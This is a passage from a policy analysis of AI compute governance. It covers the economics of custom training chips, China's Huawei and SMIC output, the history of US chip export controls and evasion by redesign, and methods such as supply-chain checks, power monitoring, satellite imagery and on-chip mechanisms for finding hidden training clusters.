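Jalapeño is therefore fair evidence that a new team can now design a competitive AI chip quickly, but we can learn little from it about cost, which matters more for the break-even condition. AI can save labor, but it does not make masks, wafers or memory cheaper. It also does little to shorten the stages after tape-out. Shan and colleagues date Jalapeño's tape-out to late 2025, about a year before the planned deployment.

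Still, AI-assisted design looks like the most likely way to lower the economic barrier. If AI cut the design cost from $500 million to $50 million, a chip that halved the cost of training would recover that cost after replacing 2,500 GPUs, fewer than a training run of 10^25 operations uses. Today's models are much better than the 2024 and 2025 models available to Jalapeño's designers. A tenfold reduction in design cost within a few years is possible, though no published project has come close to demonstrating it for a training chip.

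### Companies, start-ups and small groups

Large AI and cloud companies easily pass the break-even point. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was building its own chip design team (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*). OpenAI also has its own chip, but did not design it for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

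These companies can save money even if their chip is no better technically, because they no longer pay an outside seller's profit margin. That saving alone doesn't shrink a cluster or reduce its power draw, so it doesn't make a training run easier to hide. The companies are also large, well-known developers that training-run thresholds are meant to cover.

Start-ups can raise enough money to design a chip, but they need customers to earn it back. ifeng, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic considered buying the chip start-up MatX for about $7 billion in 2026 before dropping the idea. That is 14 times the assumed design cost, though the price mostly reflects what a buyer hoped to gain from the team and its technology.

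Start-ups matter more as sellers than as secret developers. Someone who buys finished chips from a company such as Cerebras pays only a share of the design cost and does not have to wait two years, so the break-even condition offers no protection. Protection depends instead on whether the seller must find out who its customers are and what they plan to do.

A small group could afford the cheap designs that Khazraee and colleagues modeled, but would gain very little from them. Their 28-nanometer neural-network chip would cost $4.3 million to design. A server built around it would use about 7.4 watts for each trillion operations per second, so matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about 7.3 kilowatts, compared with the roughly 1 kilowatt a data center needs for each H100. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but a training run of 10^25 operations that needs 2.9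 megawatts with H100s would need about 21 megawatts with the cheaper chip, which would make the group's cluster much easier to find.

The hardware would cost about $13,000 for the peak speed of an H100, which looks cheap because the cost model excludes any seller's markup. But the accelerator was designed for networks that fit in 64 linked units. A network with 100 billion weights needs far more memory and communication, and adding those would cancel most of the savings.

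A small group that wanted to use a leading process would also have few manufacturers to choose from. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 chipmakers with the most advanced factories in 2002 and 2003, but only 4 by 2016. Even established designers can have trouble getting manufacturing capacity. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* lists Biren, Moore Threads and two other Chinese companies that design AI chips but rely on outside foundries. After new US restrictions in November 2026, an industry analyst told Yicai that such firms might have to reassess when they could get capacity, even if they had enough orders.

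### China's own chips

A state can build its own chips to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, even if buying GPUs would be cheaper. China has a strong reason to do so because the United States restricts its access to Nvidia's best products. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than 14 times the assumed cost of designing a chip.

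Huawei's output is still much smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined speed of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's chips will have the combined speed of 23 million. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

The foundry SMIC makes most of the processors. It can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) gives SMIC's total capacity as about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but only a small part is suitable for AI chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity will be 60,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026, equivalent to about 135,000 eight-inch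 wafers, or 12% of the total.

Memory is a tighter limit than processors. Huawei had relied on a stockpile that included 2.9 million TSMC-made processor dies, and Chinese buyers had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because of specialization. Half of the 1.5 million chips are the 950PR version, which probably uses slower memory that a Chinese supplier can make in quantity. Huawei designed this version for the part of inference in which the model reads a prompt, because that work needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The design helps Huawei get around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, but mainly for inference. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth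 memory alone, its total output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese developers can train large models on these chips, though Epoch AI describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented and expects training on them to cost more. Huawei itself has used them for a training run of just over 10^25 operations. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

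A few percent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing compared with any threshold. On paper, chips with the combined speed of 880,000 H100s could perform 30 training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each taking 100 days. Buyers outside China can get few of these chips, because Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide while Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

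One Chinese site could complete such a run alone. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000.

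The Huawei Horinger data center has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or 72 days if weaker software halved the utilization. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an actual H100 needs. China can reach the thresholds by using more chips to make up for their lower efficiency, but analysts can then find the data center from its cooling towers.

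## What chip export controls have shown

US export controls are the longest-running real-world test of hardware thresholds, and part of the reason China depends on less efficient chips. The US has restricted foreign sales of computers by speed since the Cold War. Chip companies have repeatedly designed products to stay within the limits, and the government has changed what it measures several times in response.

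### Supercomputers and high-precision arithmetic

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, the formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, but the reduction was much smaller. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two thirds, and one on 8-bit numbers as five twelfths. Under TPP, an 8-bit operation counts an eighth as much as a 64-bit one.

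Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limit. In 1996 an American company needed a license to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS. By 2002 the limit was 190,000, about 27 times as high. Apple mocked the controls in a 1999 advertisement that surrounded its new desktop computer with tanks and said the government had classified it as a weapon. The limit on individual machines also did little to stop buyers from connecting many cheap computers into a fast one.

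In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The formula is

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second).

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion actual operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. Vector machines usually came closer to their peak speed on large scientific simulations, so the weights roughly corrected for utilization, which TPP does not do.

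Simulating nuclear weapons requires precise arithmetic, so APP was a sensible way to single out machines for that work, but AI developers moved toward numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of about 20 with the lower weight. The newer B300 is about 2.5 times as fast at AI work, but its APP is only about 0.4 because Nvidia removed most of its 64-bit circuits. A chip that can't multiply 64-bit numbers scores zero. Specializing chips for AI therefore took them out of an older threshold's scope, even though no one was trying to avoid it.

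### The A800 and H800

The chip threshold of October 2022 applied only to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was covered because it scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it released the H800, an H100 with the same limit on its links. Chinese companies could buy both chips without a license, and the H800 matched the H100's 16-bit speed.

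| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

Slower links were meant to be a choke point and did hamper training, but engineers could work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It reported setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or only about 15%, to manage communication.

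*Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds two mistakes in the 2022 rule. Officials underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and they put too much weight on link speed. The limit on link speed was also easy to evade, because a manufacturer could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later.

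### The H20 and the missing memory limit

The government closed this gap in October 2023. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that chips the 2022 controls didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as chips they did cover. BIS dropped the link test and adopted limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

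The new rule had a strict category for the strongest chips and a lighter one for somewhat weaker chips. The lighter category began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 cutoffs.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies against redesigning products to get around the limits. If a redesigned chip let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government first required a license for the H20 in April 2025, 16 months later and under a different president.

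The H20 has 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H100, which the United States had banned. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 195,000 H20s, compared with 29,000 H100s. But the speed of generating a single answer depends mostly on memory, and the H20's memory is 19% faster, so it can generate that answer faster than the H100.

Basing the threshold on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, looked like a reasonable compromise when training was the main concern. Its limitations became more important as reinforcement learning grew, because reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, and a chip designed to stay under an arithmetic limit can still do that well.

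The April 2025 letter to Nvidia covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials were now controlling properties that the published threshold did not measure. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August the government began to grant licenses after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

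BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had already restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself, which Chinese chipmakers need whatever processor they design. This control has probably mattered more for China's own accelerators than any change to the TPP limits, because memory now limits Huawei's output more than processors do.

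### A limit drawn around existing chips

In January 2026 the government finally included memory bandwidth in a published threshold, but it did so to relax the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary kind of memory chip, and high-bandwidth memory is made by stacking it. Sellers still need a license to export chips below both limits to China, but officials now decide each case on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse.

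The two limits closely match existing products. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000. Officials based these limits on chips they had already decided to let through, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed its chips to fit the limits.

The policy's conditions are more relevant to specialized chips than its numerical limits. A chip qualifies only if it was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. So a company can't design a new chip to fit those limits, and it can't use the policy for a product made only for China. This is the first of the chip thresholds to include a direct defense against redesign. The drawback is that the eligible products will age, and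 newer ones can't qualify to replace them.

The rule also requires a US-based laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test a sample of chips from each shipment and confirm their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. This independent measurement is rare, since most compute rules rely on developers' own figures. However, it works only when a seller applies for a license and hands over the chips.

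A limit on DRAM bandwidth would also fail to cover a chip that doesn't use DRAM. Groq's LPU has only on-chip memory, so its DRAM bandwidth is zero, but it generates text faster than most GPUs. Entry 3A090 covers the LPU anyway because its TPP is about 6,000 with 8-bit numbers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the H200 policy and a simultaneous push in Congress to restrict remote access to chips as "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve. This makes it hard to treat the history of these limits as an experiment. Some changes corrected a technical mistake, but raising the TPP limit for case-by-case review from 4,800 to 21,000 reflects a different view of how much computing China should have.

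### The Sophgo case

Nvidia designed its Chinese chips openly and published their specifications. The case that most resembles a secret custom chip involved a foundry.

Since September 2020, US rules have prevented TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC informed the US government. Reuters then reported that the processor matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Micree Zhan, a co-founder of the Bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo.

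Sophgo said it had followed the law, had never done business with Huawei directly or indirectly, and had given TSMC a detailed report to show it was not involved. The public record doesn't explain how a processor matching Sophgo's order ended up in a Huawei product. In January 2025 the US government nevertheless added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts sales to named organizations. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

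Dylan Patel and colleagues put Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made processors at 2.9 million, though they may not all have come by the same route. Huawei's newer 910C combines two processors, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million chips, with a combined speed of roughly 1.1 million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, so a failure at one foundry may have supplied the equivalent of over a year's output from the country's leading chip program.

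TSMC had some official guidance on suspicious orders at the time. In its October 2023 rule, BIS had named 13 Chinese design companies whose orders needed a license. It had also told foundries to investigate any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about performance. BIS later acknowledged gaps in both tests. An unlisted company can place the order, and a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the performance limits. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never learn what memory goes beside the processor or how many processors go into one product.

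### What a foundry can check

In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with its most advanced AI chips. The foundry due diligence rule followed in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the change as a move away from relying on what designers and buyers said about their own chips.

The rule reverses the burden of proof by presuming that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled data-center chip. The foundry or packaging company can overcome that presumption in three ways:

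1. The designer is "approved", meaning that US officials have vetted it, or "authorized", which at first covered most designers based in Taiwan and allied countries if the foundry reported their orders.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

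The count may rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for products without high-bandwidth memory. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't join the list, because Bureau of Industry and Security officials think the Chinese government could press it to give foundries false information.

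Every three months, foundries also have to tell the government which chips they sold to authorized designers and in what quantities. They must answer a set of questions about each of these customers, such as whether the buyer seems to be paying too much or has given a shipping agent as the final destination. These reports may be a bigger obstacle than the transistor count for someone who wants a secret training chip made, because they create a record even when the order goes through.

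The method of counting transistors turns out to matter for specialized chips. Google's TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,400, while Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion and a TPP of 4,992. Per transistor, the TPU has more than twice the TPP, so an honest count of its transistors would make it look harmless. But the rule does not use the actual number. It uses

approximate transistor count = chip area × transistors that the process can fit into that area.

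TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TPU v4 covers a little under 600 square millimeters, so the formula gives roughly 50 billion transistors, well over the limit. A foundry can do this calculation for any design without knowing what the circuits are for.

The formula can still miss a chip made with an older process. Groq's LPU, a 14-nanometer chip of about 725 square millimeters, has 26.8 billion transistors, and the formula gives a somewhat lower number. Both figures are under 30 billion, although the chip's TPP of 6,000 is above the control limit. Falling under 30 billion doesn't exempt such a chip from export licensing, but it means the foundry again has to rely on the designer for the performance figure. The LPU was designed for inference and has very little memory, so it is weak evidence of a gap for training chips. It does show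 that transistor counts, like TPP, describe GPUs better than they describe other chips.

### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, narrowed the ways around the presumption for chip designers in countries that need a license for advanced AI chips. Its stated purpose is to give the US government oversight of those countries' companies when they use advanced factories elsewhere.

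*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that a transistor count from the foundry or packaging company no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country on the US lists of concern. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The only remaining way to overcome it is approved or authorized status. Companies with Chinese parents can't get either, so their advanced chips need a license however small the chips are.

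According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia that order chips with transistor counts kept below the limit. The designers who relied on that limit were mostly smaller ones without approved status. An honest start-up in Singapore that makes camera chips now has to either persuade American officials to vet it or apply for a license. Korean foundries and packaging firms worry about losing such customers.

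Less has changed for designers in Taiwan and allied countries. Their automatic authorization was due to end on April 13, 2026, after which they would have had to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to the end of December, so they still have it. Officials wanted to keep chips away from China, so the rule's requirements depend on where a designer comes from. The rule is much less useful against a dangerous developer in, say, Germany or Japan, apart from the record that the foundry's reports create.

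The rule's other main part covers renting chips. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could use them over the internet in a data center abroad. US officials had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a license to supply controlled chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are based, or have parent companies based, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

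Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives about 760 H100s. Their combined peak speed is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, slightly below the level at which Anthony Aguirre's proposal would require a license for a cluster. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just short of the European training-run threshold, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore quite strict for pretraining a very large model, but it leaves enough computing for fine-tuning, many narrow models and a lot of inference.

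This is in effect a cluster threshold, and it addresses some problems that the treaty proposals also face. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12,000,000 limit can cover several data centers if they are networked to share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one service between buildings. The rule also applies when a data center changes customers after buying its chips. Operators that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

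Because the limit is set in TPP, it applies to custom accelerators as well as GPUs, no matter how little electricity the accelerators use. But the rule covers only chips that are already controlled, so it would not apply to a data center that used only individually exempt chips.

Officials took a long time to get this far. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 controls, described officials as already "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service". The table compares that delay with the others.

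| Problem | When it became visible | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 limits | 11 months |
| H20 | Around the end of 2023 | License requirement, April 2025 | About 16 months |
| TSMC-made processor in a Huawei chip | October 2024 | Foundry rule, January 2025 | 3 months |
| Remote access from China | By October 2023 | November 2026 rule | About 3 years |

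### Two ways to read the record

A pessimist can point out that every performance limit since 2022 has led to a chip just below it. The limit on the speed of links between chips led to the A800, and the limit on arithmetic led to the H20. On this view, designers will always put the most effort into whatever the rule doesn't measure. Specialized chips would give them more freedom to do this than GPUs do, because designers can trade off arithmetic, memory and communication to suit one task. *Where the Chips Fall* also counts Huawei's Mate 60 Pro against the controls. The phone, released in 2023, contained a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold China's factories at older processes.

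The limits still made the redesigned chips worse, which was their purpose. H800 owners had to use part of each chip for communication, and H20 owners gave up 85% of the arithmetic speed. Each revision of the rules also closed gaps in the last one, so a designer today has to stay below limits on both arithmetic speed and performance density, and officials may restrict other chips by letter. Most importantly, the control on manufacturing has held better than the limits on performance. Huawei can design a competitive accelerator, but its expected output for 2026 has only about 4% of the combined speed of Nvidia's, mainly because of what its suppliers can't make or buy.

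The optimist's reading fits the evidence better for states that want millions of chips. A single failed foundry check can let many processors through, as Huawei's stockpile shows, but a country can't rely on such failures for a steady supply. SMIC has made real but slow progress since the Mate 60 Pro.

The record of export controls is less reassuring about a developer who needs only one large training run. Regulators took between three months and three years to respond to problems that were already public, while a run of the size used in these examples takes 100 days. Export controls that come a year late give China a year's worth of better chips but can still work afterward, whereas a dangerous model may already exist if the rule against training it comes a year late.

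Officials also learned about the main problems because the chips were being sold. Nvidia advertised the A800 and H20, and TechInsights could take apart a Huawei chip because customers had bought some. A group that kept all its chips in its own data center would give investigators no data sheet or sample. The best remaining places to notice the chip would then be the foundry and the memory and packaging companies.

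Few people trying to get around the controls seem to have designed a new chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes persistent attempts to obtain controlled chips through intermediaries and shell companies. That is much easier than having a training chip designed. Even Huawei's Ascend processors were its main commercial product, made in the millions, rather than designed for one forbidden training run.

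## Finding hidden clusters and writing rules that cover any chip

A rule that counts every operation correctly still fails if regulators don't know the cluster exists. Investigators looking for GPUs can start with Nvidia's sales records. But a developer that designs a chip for its own use doesn't sell it, so investigators have to look at the developer's suppliers, staff and electricity supply.

### What authorities can observe

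Some signals depend on recognizing a known product, while others work for any chip.

| Signal | Does it work for a custom chip? |
|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | Only if the maker or owner registers the chip |
| Foundry orders | Yes, where foundries check and report their customers |
| Purchases of high-bandwidth memory | Yes, unless the chip uses another kind of memory |
| Orders for advanced packaging | Yes, if the chip needs it |
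| Electricity use | Yes, but an efficient chip gives a weaker signal |
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Yes, and designing a chip involves more people |
| Functions built into the chip | Only if the designer includes them |

Ownership records for known chips are fairly good. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. By the paper's estimate, investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips without a known owner. A secret custom chip would probably not appear in any of these counts, because nobody would know to include it.

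Such a chip would not show up in suppliers' production totals either, because so few would be needed. The training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs 9,800 chips if each is three times as fast as an H100. About 60 large processors fit on a 12-inch wafer, so the order would take around 200 wafers, allowing for defects. SMIC alone was expected to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If each chip had eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the order would use about 78,000 stacks, while Chinese buyers have obtained 13 million from abroad. Suppliers therefore have to check each customer, as the US foundry rules already require to some extent.

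Few companies would have to do this. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to a processor. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors start with memory and processor factories, then follow the parts through packaging, testing and server assembly. This would work much less well in a country that makes its own processors and memory and wants to keep the project secret.

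People are a more promising source there. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 research staff and the main chip companies employ about a million people, of whom a few thousand may be crucial. They suggest monitoring chip companies rather than individual engineers, because a small group would struggle to make a chip without those companies. Their draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

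The drafters rate how useful each signal is at different cluster sizes. For one country checking on another, they consider satellite images very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents but not at 100, and supply-chain records and whistleblowers very useful down to 16. These ratings are the drafters' own judgment. The supply-chain rating relies partly on sales records from companies such as Nvidia, Cerebras and Groq, so it is too optimistic for a chip that nobody sells.

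### How much power a hidden cluster would use

*How to Catch a GPU* allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100. Cooling and electrical losses vary between data centers, so the table also gives results for 1.4 kilowatts. The table again uses the run of 10^26 operations in 100 days and assumes that each custom chip draws as much power as an H100.

| Chip | Number needed | Power at 1 kW each | Power at 1.4 kW each | What would still be visible |
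|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 41 MW | Large cooling plant and a heavy power connection |
| Three times as efficient | 9,800 | 10 MW | 14 MW | Cooling plant that looks too big for the building |
| Ten times as efficient | 2,900 | 3 MW | 4 MW | A steady load in the electricity company's records |

A 41-megawatt site would have about a quarter of the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, but it would still be unusual. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though they probably missed some company-owned and Chinese ones. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so a 4-megawatt site would be one of a much larger group.

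The 14-megawatt cluster would stand out mainly because of its cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* calculates that 10 megawatts of AI hardware fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data center of around 1 megawatt can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel.

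Tests on satellite images point to a similar limit. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample is very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But these results apply only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, the study does not rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

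A threefold gain in efficiency would bring the cluster close to the limit of what satellites can detect. A tenfold gain would put it well below that limit, but no published training result supports a gain that large.

Electricity companies can detect smaller sites than satellites can, because a training cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection but found no published study of how often it would mistake other computing for AI training. A government hiding its own project would also be unlikely to share its electricity records with foreign inspectors.

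Inspectors can settle doubtful cases by visiting the site. The draft treaty would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year, with access within 24 hours. That number is enough only if other evidence has already narrowed the search. The council that approves inspections would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

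### Mechanisms inside the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its server that let someone else check or limit how the owner uses it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several. In a location check, the chip replies to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. In metered licensing, the chip uses up a license as it computes and slows down or stops when the license runs out. Another mechanism limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which prevents the owner from combining them into a large training cluster.

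A related method, attestation, lets an owner prove what software a chip is running. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a report about the software. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without seeing the developer's data.

These functions need not take up much of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie with 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. Protecting the blocks from an owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time is harder. The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

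The bigger problem is that designers of custom chips can leave these mechanisms out. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of their study of such mechanisms that building them into a chip requires substantial help from its manufacturer and probably years of work for each type of accelerator. They also suggest adding equipment later, such as a network card that monitors the data entering and leaving the chip. Such a card might work with an unfamiliar chip, but inspectors could install it only after finding the cluster.

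*Part III* of the same study (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concedes that nothing technical would stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the built-in mechanisms. It therefore proposes that inspectors register chip factories as well as chips, and make random visits to look for production lines making unregistered AI chips. The mechanisms would still help indirectly, because investigators who can check most GPUs remotely have more time to look for everything else.

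If inspectors find a chip they cannot monitor, the treaty draft requires the owner to switch it off and inspectors to confirm that it stays off. This rule works for any design and gives owners a reason to cooperate, but it would also shut down some harmless machines.

### Seven ways to define the hardware

Inspectors who find an unfamiliar chip also need a rule that covers it. The table shows how seven definitions apply to an H100, Groq's inference-only LPU, and Mythic's analog chip, which stores 80 million weights and is rated at 25 trillion operations per second. The limits on a cluster's speed and memory are the treaty draft's 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes. The results for the analog chip are based on the assumptions that it works with 8-bit numbers and that its memory cells count as memory.

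| Definition | H100 GPU | Inference-only ASIC | Analog chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product list | Covered once listed | Covered once listed | Covered once listed |
| Peak performance of one chip (US rule) | Covered | Covered, with a TPP of about 6,000 | Far below the limit, and probably excluded if purely analog |
| Speed in H100-equivalents | Limit reached at 16 chips | At about 42 chips | At about 1,270 chips |
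| Total memory | Limit reached at 16 chips | At about 5,600 chips | At about 16,000 chips |
| Transistor count and process | Covered | Can fall below 30 billion transistors | Missed if made with an old process |
| Energy use | Covered if the site is large | Covered, though it cannot do a full training run | Low reading if the chip is efficient |
| Speed on a reference training task | Measured directly | Scores zero | Scores zero unless it can train |

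A product list is easy for customs officers to use, but it cannot include a chip that officials have never heard of. A definition based on peak performance avoids this problem. Aarne and Petrie consider the US definition of October 2023 a success because buyers switched from buying legal substitutes to smuggling. That is too generous, since Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s legally under that definition.

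H100-equivalents are the best single measure for digital chips because a faster chip counts for more. Applying the measure to an analog chip first requires agreement on how many digital operations its work is equivalent to. The treaty draft also prevents developers from lowering their operation count by training with numbers that have fewer bits. They must count both the actual operations and the equivalent number at 16 bits, then use whichever is higher.

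Limits on computing speed can miss a cluster of slow chips with a lot of memory. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could avoid compute rules by spreading training over many small sites unless authorities combine several kinds of monitoring. Rahman estimates that one proposed remedy, a memory threshold like the one in the treaty draft, would raise the cost of getting around the European threshold by about half without affecting ordinary research workstations.

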